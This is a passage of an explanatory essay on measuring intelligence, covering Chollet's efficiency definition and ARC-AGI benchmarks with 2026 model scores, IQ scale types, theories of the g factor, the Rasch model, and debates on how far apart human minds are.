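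*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. That is hard to accept during the hour-long test, when the machine says just what a sensible person might say. Its behaviour would reveal the lack of intelligence once the hour ended, but Block points out that the programmers could prepare the machine in the same way for a test of any fixed length.

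### Skill in proportion to what a system was given

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, taking account of its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalize to those tasks. He accounts for priors and experience because skill alone doesn't show that a system learns efficiently. If a person plays chess well, we can infer that she is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer this about a program, because its skill may come from built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data.

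The scope is the set of tasks on which we compare systems, along with a judgement of how much each task is worth. Skill is the average score that a system's finished method would get on new examples of a task.

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts. Chollet measures them using the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter did for simplicity. If the system's starting state already supplies a fifth of the shortest program that solves the task, its priors are 0.2. Knowledge unrelated to the task adds almost nothing to this value.

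Experience is the relevant new information that a system receives while learning, measured on the same scale. If a course has a hundred lessons and a quick pupil understands it after ten, the other ninety add nothing to her experience because they contain nothing new to her. All hundred count as experience for a slow pupil who needs every lesson to understand the course.

Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution is still missing if we have only the system's starting state and the simplest rule that fits the training examples. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. One at −0.75 is labeled "false" and one at 0.15 is labeled "true". The simplest rule is that everything above zero is true, but the next point, at −0.1, is also true. A program that stored the first two points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got this right, though it is longer. Chollet thinks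 the simplest summary of the past can prepare a system poorly for the future, whereas Legg and Hutter expected intelligent agents to prefer simple explanations.

In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

and a system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over the scope. The full formula also allows for the different courses of training that a system might go through, and gives no credit for the ones that fail. Block's machine scores close to zero, because its programmers built in the whole solution and left it nothing to generalize.

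Chollet claims only that this definition is useful for research, not that it is the one true definition. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, doubts that our sprawling everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

### Five examples or five thousand

Suppose two programs learn to spot forgeries of one customer's signature equally well, but one needs 5 examples and the other 5,000. We can set value and skill at 1 and assume both programs start with a fifth of the solution and face a generalization difficulty of 0.6.

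If each example contains 16% of the solution and the fast program absorbs all of it, the program's experience is 5 × 0.16, or 0.8. The slow program absorbs so little that each example still contains, on average, 8% of the solution that it hasn't learned, so its experience is 5,000 × 0.08, or 400. The last two rows of the table show the case where an engineer has built most of the solution into the fast program. Little is then left to generalize, so the generalization difficulty must fall too.

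| Program | Examples | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5,000 | 0.2 | 400 | 0.6 | 0.0015 |
| Fast | 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fast, 90% built in | 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | at most 0.1 | at most 0.1 |
| Fast, 99.9% built in | 5 | 0.999 | 0.001 | at most 0.001 | at most 0.001 |

With equal priors, the fast program scores 400 times as high as the slow one. If 90% of the solution was built in, the fast program may still be far ahead. If 99.9% was built in, it falls behind, and the slow program, which needed 5,000 examples, counts as more intelligent. Someone who saw only the five examples and the final result couldn't tell which of the three fast programs it was.

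Like Legg and Hutter's scores, such figures depend on the choice of reference machine, and nobody can compute them exactly for a real system. Chollet's practical advice is to compare systems with similar priors, set a skill level they can all reach, and see which needs the least experience to reach it.

### Puzzles that need little knowledge

To make this possible, Chollet designed a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which the second grid is a changed version of the first. In one puzzle, a red shape slides across until it touches a blue one. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has three attempts to draw the second from scratch.

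The puzzles don't require language, arrows or other learned symbols. They draw on "core knowledge", which some developmental psychologists think people are born with and share with other animals. It includes the expectations that objects hold together and don't vanish and that some things act with goals, as well as a sense of small numbers and basic geometry. If everyone starts with this much and gets the same few examples, a difference in scores should reflect a difference in learning.

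Chollet also kept some puzzles secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them. But the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that this protection has weakened. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful solutions, until few of the hidden puzzles are new to it. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 in its reasoning. ARC-AGI files use those codes for the two colours, but nobody had told the model the codes or the name of the test.

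### Counting moves against a human baseline

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough for the player to learn the basic idea by trial and error, and later levels combine what she has learned. Finding out the rules takes moves, so the number of moves a new player needs reflects how efficiently she learns as well as how well she plays.

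ARC Prize compares this number with a human baseline. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it (the higher of the two middle numbers if there are two). The system's score is

(human actions / system's actions)².

If the baseline is 20 actions and a system takes 40, it scores 25%, because the ratio of the two is squared. Squaring penalizes wasted actions more heavily, since the system would otherwise score 50%. ARC Prize says it caps each level's score at 115% so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the total, but its published formula squares the cap too, which would allow 132%.

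Later levels have more weight: in a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15 for the last. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth, which earns it a quarter of that level's credit, and never completes the fifth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%. Efficient play on early levels can't make up for missing later ones, because a system that completes only the first four can score at most 10/15. The overall score is the average across all games.

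ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level. A typical person might not complete them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from play records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The hidden games that ARC Prize uses for official scores are harder, so the average person may well do worse on them.

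ARC Prize also showed that a score on the public games can mean little. It released a program, a small working version of Block's machine, that scores 100% on all of them by replaying moves that people had made.

### Six months of scores

According to the April version of *ARC-AGI-3*, the best model at the launch in March 2026 was Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% on hidden games. In July, ARC Prize's page on Claude Opus 5 reported a score of 30.16%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

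With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once one of these models had worked out a game's rules, it generally played about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected even a successful AI to need far more exploration than a person. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, as saying that Astra's efficiency in learning to solve new environments is a step change.

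News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage did this too, and that the two models used different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

### Why one model got two scores

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. A woman who forgot her thoughts after every move of a game and had to rely on a notebook would probably learn the rules more slowly than if she could remember her thinking, although she would be equally clever in both cases.

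How efficiently Astra learns depends heavily on what it is allowed to remember. Its scores of 62.7% and 99.9% also came from different settings for how much it reasons, but at the setting that gave 62.7%, the Provider Adapter raised the score to 98.6%.

The harness may not fully explain Astra's score, although TNW's headline suggests it does. In July OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same two features, preserved reasoning and condensed histories, and its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. That is far below what Astra scored on harder games with similar help. A good memory seems to be necessary for learning these games efficiently, but it isn't enough.

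The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other because it treats every company's model alike. For comparing models with people, the Provider Adapter seems closer to the human testers' conditions, since people remember their own reasoning while they play. ARC Prize now reports both scores, though it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

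Other harnesses give a model knowledge as well as memory. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, whose designers had studied a few of the public games. In another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness seems to have supplied strategies that happened to suit the first game, so much of the 97.1% came from the designers' skill. Strands Agents claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its software. We should be similarly careful about this claim, because the company reported the score itself, and ARC Prize warns against treating self-reported scores as evidence of progress towards AGI.

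### Actions, energy or money

An ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the actions a player takes in the game. A model can evaluate a thousand possible moves before it makes one, and only that one is counted. We could reasonably object that the score leaves out most of the model's work.

Measured by cost, Astra was about 27 times less efficient than the human testers, although it took about half as many actions. Its run with the Provider Adapter cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while the testers cost about $12.78 for each game they tried, before bonuses. ARC Prize also calculated that powering the testers' brains with electricity would have cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. That figure is hard to compare with Astra's bill, which presumably covers much more than electricity.

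ARC Prize counts actions because they expose a player to danger and waste. A robot defusing a bomb should think for as long as it can and touch as little as possible. For a program that runs on a phone all day, we would care more about energy. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as other things a definition could count, but he chose information because he thought it would help research most. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, so even the organisation behind the test doesn't rely on actions alone.

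This is a good reply to the complaint that counting actions is arbitrary, but it means that when we call one learner more efficient than another, we have to say what it uses less of.

### Whether reading the internet counts as practice

Astra may need only a few dozen moves to learn a game, but it had a great deal of training before it started. Developers now train language models on trillions of words. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would encounter only about 330 million in thirty years. If the training text counts as experience, the model looks like an extremely slow learner.

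Chollet's definition considers only relevant information, so most of what a model reads hardly counts. A million pages about tax law don't help with a game in which a red block slides towards a blue one. Joscha Bach therefore applies a different standard when he remarks that a truly intelligent system would have read less than people have. But some of what a model reads may be very relevant, and the ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't account for it.

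How efficient a learner looks also depends on when we start counting examples. Suppose the slow program from the signature example has finished its 5,000 examples and then learns to spot forgeries of a second customer's signature after five. It looks like a fast learner with a lot of built-in knowledge if we start with the second customer, but it still looks slow if we include the first. Both descriptions are accurate. Developers who say that a trained model learns quickly are counting only what it sees after training, while critics who mention the size of its training data are counting the training too.

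Defenders of the machines often reply that people were also trained, over hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Chollet partly accepts this, since innate knowledge counts among a person's priors. But the information people are born with matters here, not the time it took to evolve, and he argues that natural selection passes on very little information, and only about things that stay the same for many generations. A human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, and most of it has nothing to do with solving puzzles.

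Even a little innate knowledge about objects and contact might supply much of the solution to a simple puzzle, because the solution can be very short. Chollet deals with this by using puzzles for which machines could have the same knowledge, which seems fair. The harder problem is that he counts innate knowledge about the world as priors, but innate ways of learning as part of intelligence. By that standard, if training taught Astra how ARC-AGI-3 games tend to work, that should count against it, but if training taught it how to explore any unfamiliar situation, that should count as intelligence. Chollet admits that the line between the two is partly subjective, and we can't tell from a high score on the games which of them Astra learned.

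We could get some evidence by changing the games. If Astra learned just as quickly when the rules broke some of the usual expectations, for example by making objects vanish whenever they stopped moving, it would be harder to explain its success by familiarity with similar games.

### Whether the puzzles measure only skill at puzzles

Many people are good at crosswords but not especially good at anything else, and the same could be true of a model that does well at ARC-AGI-3. A model can also do badly at ARC-AGI-3 and well at other things. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, although OpenAI says it had solved longstanding problems in mathematics and completed Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI attributes much of the low score to the harness, but even with a better one the model fell short of OpenAI's estimate of the average tester's score.

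ARC Prize points out that the earlier puzzles gave a useful warning, because scores on them rose when models began to reason at length, and AI systems soon became much better at programming. This is some evidence that the puzzles measured more than skill at puzzles, but it concerns only one major change, and ARC Prize identified the pattern afterwards. Chollet set a higher standard in 2019, when he said that a good test should show by experiment how closely success on it goes with success at real tasks.

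Researchers could test whether ARC-AGI-3 measures more than skill at its games by giving several models with different scores the same short introduction to an unfamiliar job, such as scheduling a warehouse's deliveries. If the models that learned the games in the fewest moves also needed the fewest corrections at work, the games would be measuring something broader. The games also behave the same way every time and have a definite end, whereas a warehouse manager may find that a supplier has changed the rules overnight, or that nobody agrees on what a good schedule is. ARC Prize accepts that its games leave out this kind of complexity, and it doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

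### Slow learners who go further

Charles Darwin wrote in his autobiography that he lacked the quickness of some clever men, such as his friend Thomas Huxley. Few people would conclude that everyone who could follow an argument faster than Darwin was more intelligent than he was. Some people learn slowly because they notice difficulties that others miss, and they may end up understanding more.

Suppose one student passes a school physics exam after two months and never gets any further. Another needs six months to pass but eventually understands general relativity. The first student learns three times as fast if we compare them on the exam, but she never succeeds if the task is to understand relativity.

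Chollet answers that the highest level a learner can reach is a separate property, which he calls potential, and that we can't meaningfully compare the efficiency of learners who end up at very different levels. He also gives a second version of his formula that uses each learner's highest level. With it, the second student could score higher, but only if we set the value of understanding relativity high enough to make up for the extra months.

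So his definition doesn't settle which of the two students is more intelligent. Deutsch cares about what a person could come to understand, so for him taking six months instead of two would make no fundamental difference. An employer who needs someone to learn a new system by Friday would choose the quick student, and might be right to, even if the slow one would be redesigning that system in ten years.

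## How much smarter one person is than another

Even if everyone agreed which of the two physics students was more intelligent, we could still ask how much more intelligent she was, just as the commenter on Overcoming Bias asked whether Einstein was 20% smarter, three times as smart or ten times as smart. We could answer that question about height by measuring both people, but it isn't obvious how to measure intelligence in a way that would answer it.

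### What numbers on a scale mean

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensations, such as how loud a noise seems. After seven years, its 19 members still disagreed. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose loudness scale they had debated, thought the members meant different things by "measurement". In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), he sorted scales by what we can conclude from the numbers on them.

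An ordinal scale gives only the order of the things it ranks. Geologists rank minerals from 1 for talc to 10 for diamond, roughly by which mineral scratches which. Topaz is 8, corundum is 9 and diamond is 10, but the difference in hardness between corundum and diamond is much greater than the difference between topaz and corundum. Numbering the three minerals 8, 20 and 500 would rank them just as well.

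On an interval scale, such as Celsius, differences also have a meaning. Warming something from 30°C to 60°C is three times as large a change as warming it from 10°C to 20°C, and this is just as true in Fahrenheit. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60°C is not twice as hot as one at 30°C, because the zero is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the same objects are at 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of only about 1.6.

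On a ratio scale, zero means that there is none of the thing. A two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank, whether we measure them in metres or feet. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale for temperature, and its zero is the lowest possible temperature. The two objects are at about 333 and 303 kelvin, so one is about 10% hotter than the other.

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that Stevens wanted researchers to use only statistics that stay the same across equally legitimate scales. This rule is a good test for the claim that one person is twice as smart as another.

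### How testers make an IQ score

Suppose Maria answers 47 of the 60 questions on an intelligence test, which is better than 97.7% of a large sample of people her age who have already taken it. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. On a normal, bell-shaped curve, about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the mean, and 97.7% score below the point two standard deviations above it. The testers set the mean IQ at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so Maria's IQ is 130. Real tests combine several shorter ones, but the main steps are similar.

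Maria's 47 correct answers affect her IQ only through her rank. If the questions had been harder and everyone had answered ten fewer correctly, her IQ would still be 130. The testers convert the scores to a bell curve, and would have done so even if the original scores had been bunched at one end.

An IQ of 100 is higher than 50% of people's, 115 is higher than 84% and 130 is higher than 97.7%. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are equal in IQ points, but the first covers 34% of the population and the second only about 14%. Neither IQ points nor percentiles show that the two steps are equal increases in intelligence. Stevens described intelligence scales as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* includes a later version of his table, which lists "Standard scores(?)", a category that includes IQ, among the interval scales, and the question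 mark seems justified.

A person with an IQ of 130 is not necessarily twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 65, because the ratio between their scores depends on the scale. The mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are conventions. On that scale, 130 is two standard deviations above the mean and 65 is two and a third below it. With a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 700 and 267, and the ratio would be 2.6, even though neither person had changed.

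We can get each of the commenter's answers in the same way, by changing the standard deviation of the IQ scale. As far as anyone knows, Einstein never took an IQ test, but people often credit him with 160, four standard deviations above the mean. Suppose he did score 160 and the commenter was average. If we keep the mean at 100 but set the standard deviation at 5, Einstein scores 120 and is 20% smarter. With a standard deviation of 50, he scores 300, three times the commenter's score, and with 225 he scores 1,000, ten times the commenter's score. All these scales rank people in the same order.

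Early IQ scores for children were ratios. Testers divided the child's mental age by her actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who did as well as the average nine-year-old scored 150. This ratio had a clear meaning, but it only compared ages. It also stopped making sense for adults, since a sixty-year-old who reasoned like an average thirty-year-old would have scored 50.

Even which of two groups has the higher average can depend on the scale. Suppose one pair of people has IQs of 100 and 130, and another pair has 116 each. The second pair has the higher average, 116 to 115. But we could instead score people by rarity, meaning the number of people we would have to test to expect one who did at least as well. An IQ of 100 then becomes 2, 116 becomes 7 and 130 becomes 44. The first pair now averages 23 and the second only 7, though the order of the four people hasn't changed.

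Stevens admitted that psychologists routinely averaged such scores, often with fruitful results. Some statisticians reject his rules altogether. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who still use his categories ignore decades of work on data analysis. A head teacher who finds that average IQ predicts how many pupils will need extra help has good reason to keep using the average, but the finding gives her no reason to say that one pupil is twice as intelligent as another.

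### The correlations behind g

Ranking people by intelligence also assumes that there is one thing to rank them by. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, although a person can have a large vocabulary and be hopeless at arithmetic. He proposed that a single general factor, which he called g, contributes to performance in every subject.

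A small example shows how psychologists extract the factor. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that the scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relation. Suppose vocabulary correlates at 0.72 with arithmetic and 0.63 with puzzles, and arithmetic correlates at 0.56 with puzzles. If g is the only thing the tests have in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their correlations with g. So the square of vocabulary's correlation with g must be

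0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81,

which makes the correlation itself 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for puzzles. Psychologists call these numbers loadings. To estimate a person's g, they average her test scores and give more weight to the tests with higher loadings.

Three tests can't show that the theory is right, because we can nearly always find three loadings that fit. A fourth test lets us check it. If the fourth test's loading is 0.6, it should correlate with the others at 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42. Real tests usually come fairly close to this pattern, but some, such as vocabulary and reading, correlate more strongly than g alone would predict, so psychologists add narrower factors. In 2019 Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham analysed 97 samples from 31 non-Western countries and found a general factor in nearly all of them. On average, the strongest factor accounted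 for about 46% of the differences in test scores.

These figures describe differences among people, so g isn't a part of the mind that we could find by studying one person. If everyone had identical abilities, there would be no correlations and no g, but each of us could be as capable as before.

Scores on tests of general intelligence predict school grades fairly well. In 2015 Bettina Roth and colleagues combined 240 samples, covering more than 100,000 pupils, and estimated a correlation of 0.54. With a correlation of this size, the higher scorer of two pupils picked at random would also have the better grades about 68% of the time.

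Predictions of job performance are weaker, and researchers disagree about how weak. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between test scores and job performance at 0.51. Employers can rate only the people they hire, whose scores vary less than those of all applicants, so researchers adjust the correlation upwards. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier adjustments were too large and put the correlation at 0.31. Two years later, a team led by Sackett estimated 0.22 from studies done in this century. At 0.22, if two workers were picked at random, the one with the higher test score would be the better worker about 57% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance. Other researchers defend larger adjustments. These findings don't conflict with Deutsch's view that nearly everyone could understand the same things, since grades and job ratings measure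 what people have done.

### Three explanations of g

The simplest explanation is that people have different amounts of a single capacity that helps with every mental task. Spearman imagined it as a kind of mental energy. Later psychologists have suggested that it is the speed at which the brain handles information, or working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind while using them.

But tests can produce the same correlations without any single capacity, as Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, pointed out in 1916. Suppose the mind has 100 small processes, and a person who is good at one is no more likely to be good at another. Vocabulary draws on 81 of them at random, arithmetic on 64 and puzzles on 49. The scores will still correlate because the tests share many of the processes, and the average correlations will be 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, the same as in the example with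 g.

In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a more detailed theory of this kind, called process overlap theory. They think that a few processes, such as keeping things in mind and ignoring distractions, are necessary for a very wide range of tests, while others matter only for tests that use words or only for tests that use shapes. Someone who is weak in one of the widely used processes will struggle with many kinds of question, and other strengths may not make up for it. On this theory, g summarizes how people do on the tests but doesn't cause them to do well.

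In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and then strengthen each other as they develop. A girl with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations, which improves her reasoning, and better reasoning helps her work out what new words mean. The team described this with equations that ecologists use for species that benefit one another. Suppose vocabulary and reasoning have unrelated limits. If each ability ends up at its own limit plus a fifth of the other's level, the two abilities will correlate at about 0.38.

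Each explanation can produce the same correlations, so the correlations alone can't establish which is right. Studies that follow people over time are more useful. In a 2017 study, Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested nearly 800 people aged 14 to 25 twice. Those who began with better vocabularies improved more in reasoning, and vice versa. Mutualism predicts this, although something the researchers didn't measure might have caused both improvements.

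Training experiments give mutualism less support. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg and two colleagues reviewed studies of working memory training and found that people improved at tasks like the ones they had practised, but not convincingly at reasoning. If abilities strongly helped each other grow, we might expect the benefit to spread, though a few weeks of practice may be too short for that. The result is also a problem for the view that g is simply working memory.

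The explanation of g matters for the question about Einstein. If g is an amount of something in the brain, researchers might one day find a natural zero and unit for it, as physicists did for temperature. If g is more like the cost of living, there is no natural zero or unit to find. The cost of living is real and useful, but it depends on how much weight statisticians give to rent and bread, and we don't expect them to discover the correct weights.

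### Doubling the odds of success

The strongest reply to all this is that we can define "twice as able" by what people do, without knowing what causes it. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model that makes this possible. He gave each person a number for ability and each question a number for difficulty. A person's odds of answering correctly, which means the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are then

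odds = ability / difficulty.

For example, an 80% chance of success is odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Testers usually work with the logarithms of these numbers, and then the chance of a correct answer is

e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b)),

where θ is the logarithm of the ability and b is the logarithm of the difficulty. Increasing θ by 0.69 doubles the odds, because *e*^0.69 is about 2.

Suppose Ann's θ is 0.69 higher than Ben's.

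| Question | Ben's chance | Ann's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 18% |
| Medium | 50% | 67% |
| Easy | 80% | 89% |
| Very easy | 98% | 99% |

Ann's odds of answering correctly are twice Ben's on every question, so we can call her twice as able without choosing a particular question. We can check this by looking at the questions that only one of them answers correctly. Ann should get about two thirds of these right, whether they are easy or hard. If she gets two thirds of the hard ones but only half of the easy ones, the model doesn't fit, and no single ratio describes their abilities.

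This improves on IQ. If everyone except Ann and Ben became better at the test, Ann's IQ would fall, but she would still be twice as able as Ben if the model fits. The Woodcock–Johnson tests, a widely used set of ability tests, already report scores based on Rasch's model, with 500 for the performance of an average ten-year-old. These scores are logarithmic, so doubling ability adds a fixed number of points. If Einstein and the commenter had both answered enough suitable questions, we might have been able to say how many times greater Einstein's odds of a correct answer were.

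The result would still depend on several choices. Someone could square Rasch's numbers for both ability and difficulty. The odds of a correct answer would then be the square root of the ratio of ability to difficulty, and the predictions for every test would be exactly the same. But Ann would now be four times as able as Ben, instead of twice as able. Rasch's formula is simpler, which is a good reason to use it, but no test result could show that it is the correct one.

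Temperature scales once had a similar problem. The physicist Ernst Mach noted that different liquids expand at different rates as they warm, so two thermometers that agree at 0°C and 100°C may disagree in between. He thought there was no fact about which liquid expanded evenly until someone chose a standard. Physicists eventually found that the laws of heat take a simpler form on one scale, which gave them a good reason to prefer it. Nobody has yet found laws of thinking that would give a similar reason to prefer Rasch's odds over the rival's.

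Counting odds instead of correct answers is also a choice. On the very easy questions, Ann gets 99 out of 100 right and Ben gets 98. Ann makes half as many mistakes as Ben, but she gets only one more answer right.

The comparison also depends on which questions testers choose. Ann might be twice as able as Ben at anagrams and half as able at geometry. On many tests the model fits poorly, because some questions separate good and bad reasoners more sharply than others. Testers can drop those questions until the model fits, but then the fit is partly a result of their selection.

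### Whether ability comes in amounts

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has a deeper objection, that psychologists can't measure ability until they show that it comes in amounts that have ratios to one another. In *History and Philosophy of Measurement* (2004), he defines measurement as estimating the ratio between an amount of something and a unit of it. A plank is two metres long because its length is twice that of a metre, and this was true before anyone measured it. Ability might have only an order, just as one apology can be more sincere than another without being 1.4 times as sincere.

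Michell thinks psychologists have mostly avoided this question, and he partly blames Stevens. *Scientific Measurement* reports that he criticised Stevens for defining measurement as assigning numbers according to any rule. If any consistent rule will do, nobody has to show that there is an amount to measure. Michell (1997) also warned that psychologists have as much at stake here as other scientists, because science is no better than opinion if its methods have no sound basis.

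Rasch's supporters often answer with a result that Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. We can't lay two people's abilities end to end, as we can with planks, but Luce and Tukey showed that we can sometimes measure two things by observing how they combine to affect a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a gas, whose volume depends on both its temperature and its pressure. If the volume follows certain patterns as we change the temperature and pressure, we can construct scales for both without starting with a scale for either. Supporters say that ability and difficulty combine in the same way to produce a chance of success.

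In 2008 Michell replied with what he called the Rasch paradox. Suppose we could remove all luck and carelessness from people's answers. Ann and Ben would then each solve every question up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it. If Ann's limit were higher, we would know that she was ahead, but we couldn't tell from their answers by how much. The Rasch model calculates the distances between people from the unpredictability of their answers, which is strange, because removing errors normally improves a measurement.

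A defender could reply that the unpredictability is part of what we want to describe. A basketball player may make 80% of her free throws, and this is a fact about her even though each throw either goes in or misses. That seems right, and it gives "twice the odds on questions like these" a clear meaning, but it doesn't show that Ann has twice as much of anything in her head.

### How far apart people are

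Chess players already use a scale much like Rasch's. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above her opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, with a draw counting as half a point each. With a 120-point lead, the ratio is about two to one. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 and the highest human rating, Magnus Carlsen's in 2014, at 2882. Carlsen is 3.6 times as good as the beginner if we divide one rating by the other, but about 160,000 times as good if we use the odds. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change the first figure but not the second.

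Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks that differences in intelligence between people look large only because we usually compare people with other people. In *My Childhood Role Model* he draws a line with a mouse at the left, then a chimp, and then the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, with plenty of room to the right for much greater minds. He measures distance by how different the brains' designs are. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and perhaps differ in a few minor genes. When Yudkowsky showed this picture at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be far off to the right.

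Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI progresses, has collected evidence that seems to support Hofstadter. AI Impacts found that machines often took decades to pass from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. We might expect them to do so quickly if the two were close together in intelligence.

| Task | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Better than any human | About 49 years |
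| Draughts | Respectable amateur | World class | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner | Better than any human | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Recognising what is in a photograph | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

The chess figure covers the period from 1957, when a program played at about a beginner's level, to 2006, when a program's rating first passed the best human's. Grace warns that the sources for the early ratings are poor.

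These times depend on how fast engineers were improving their machines as well as on how far apart people are, so machines can take different times to cross the same gap. Progress has been much faster in some recent cases. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report that between 2023 and 2026 AI systems passed expert scores on a growing set of well-defined tasks, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The shorter times are probably due to faster improvement in the machines, not to people having recently become more alike.

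Chess is also a poor way to compare people with mice, because mice can't play. The first complete chess program already played about as well as a human beginner, so machines spent almost no time below the human range. We can learn little from that about the distance between a mouse and the village idiot, which matters most in Yudkowsky's picture.

Yudkowsky could be right about brain design and Grace about performance. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that runners have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest are several times as fast as mediocre ones over a mile. Harmful mutations may make some people much worse at thinking without changing the basic design of their brains, just as one broken part can ruin a machine. The page also cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, which found that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much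 as the least productive ones. But the page notes that such differences may come partly from training or from qualities other than intelligence.

Even if we agree on what to measure, we still have to choose between differences and ratios. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* uses a measure that compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The difference between chimps and humans is 5, while the difference between mice and chimps is only 2. But chimps score five times as much as mice, and humans only three times as much as chimps, so the gap between mice and chimps is larger when measured as a ratio.

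How large the differences between people look also depends on whether we subtract or divide. Alexander mentions a sample of 46 men with brains from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, and gives 275 to 500 for chimps. The largest human brain exceeds the smallest by 450 cubic centimetres, which isn't far short of the 550 between the smallest human brain and the largest chimp brain. If we divide instead, the largest human brain is about 1.4 times the size of the smallest, which is more than twice the size of the largest chimp brain. Brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence, as Alexander accepts, but we would still have to choose between subtracting and dividing if we had a better one.

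Even how people rank can depend on the questions. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places groups of people on a scale designed for comparing AI models. On technical and scientific tests, average people score 0.55, experts with PhD-level knowledge 2.54 and top performers 4.53. On this scale, the top performers are as far above the experts as the experts are above average people.

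To get this result, the lab left out eight tests that people find easy and machines find hard, such as questions about common sense. When it put them back, average people ranked above the experts. On this scale, a test counts as difficult if AI models do badly on it. Average people had mostly taken tests of that kind, while the experts had mostly taken hard science exams. When the lab assumed that the experts would also have got full marks on the tests people find easy, most of the expert groups again ranked above average people.

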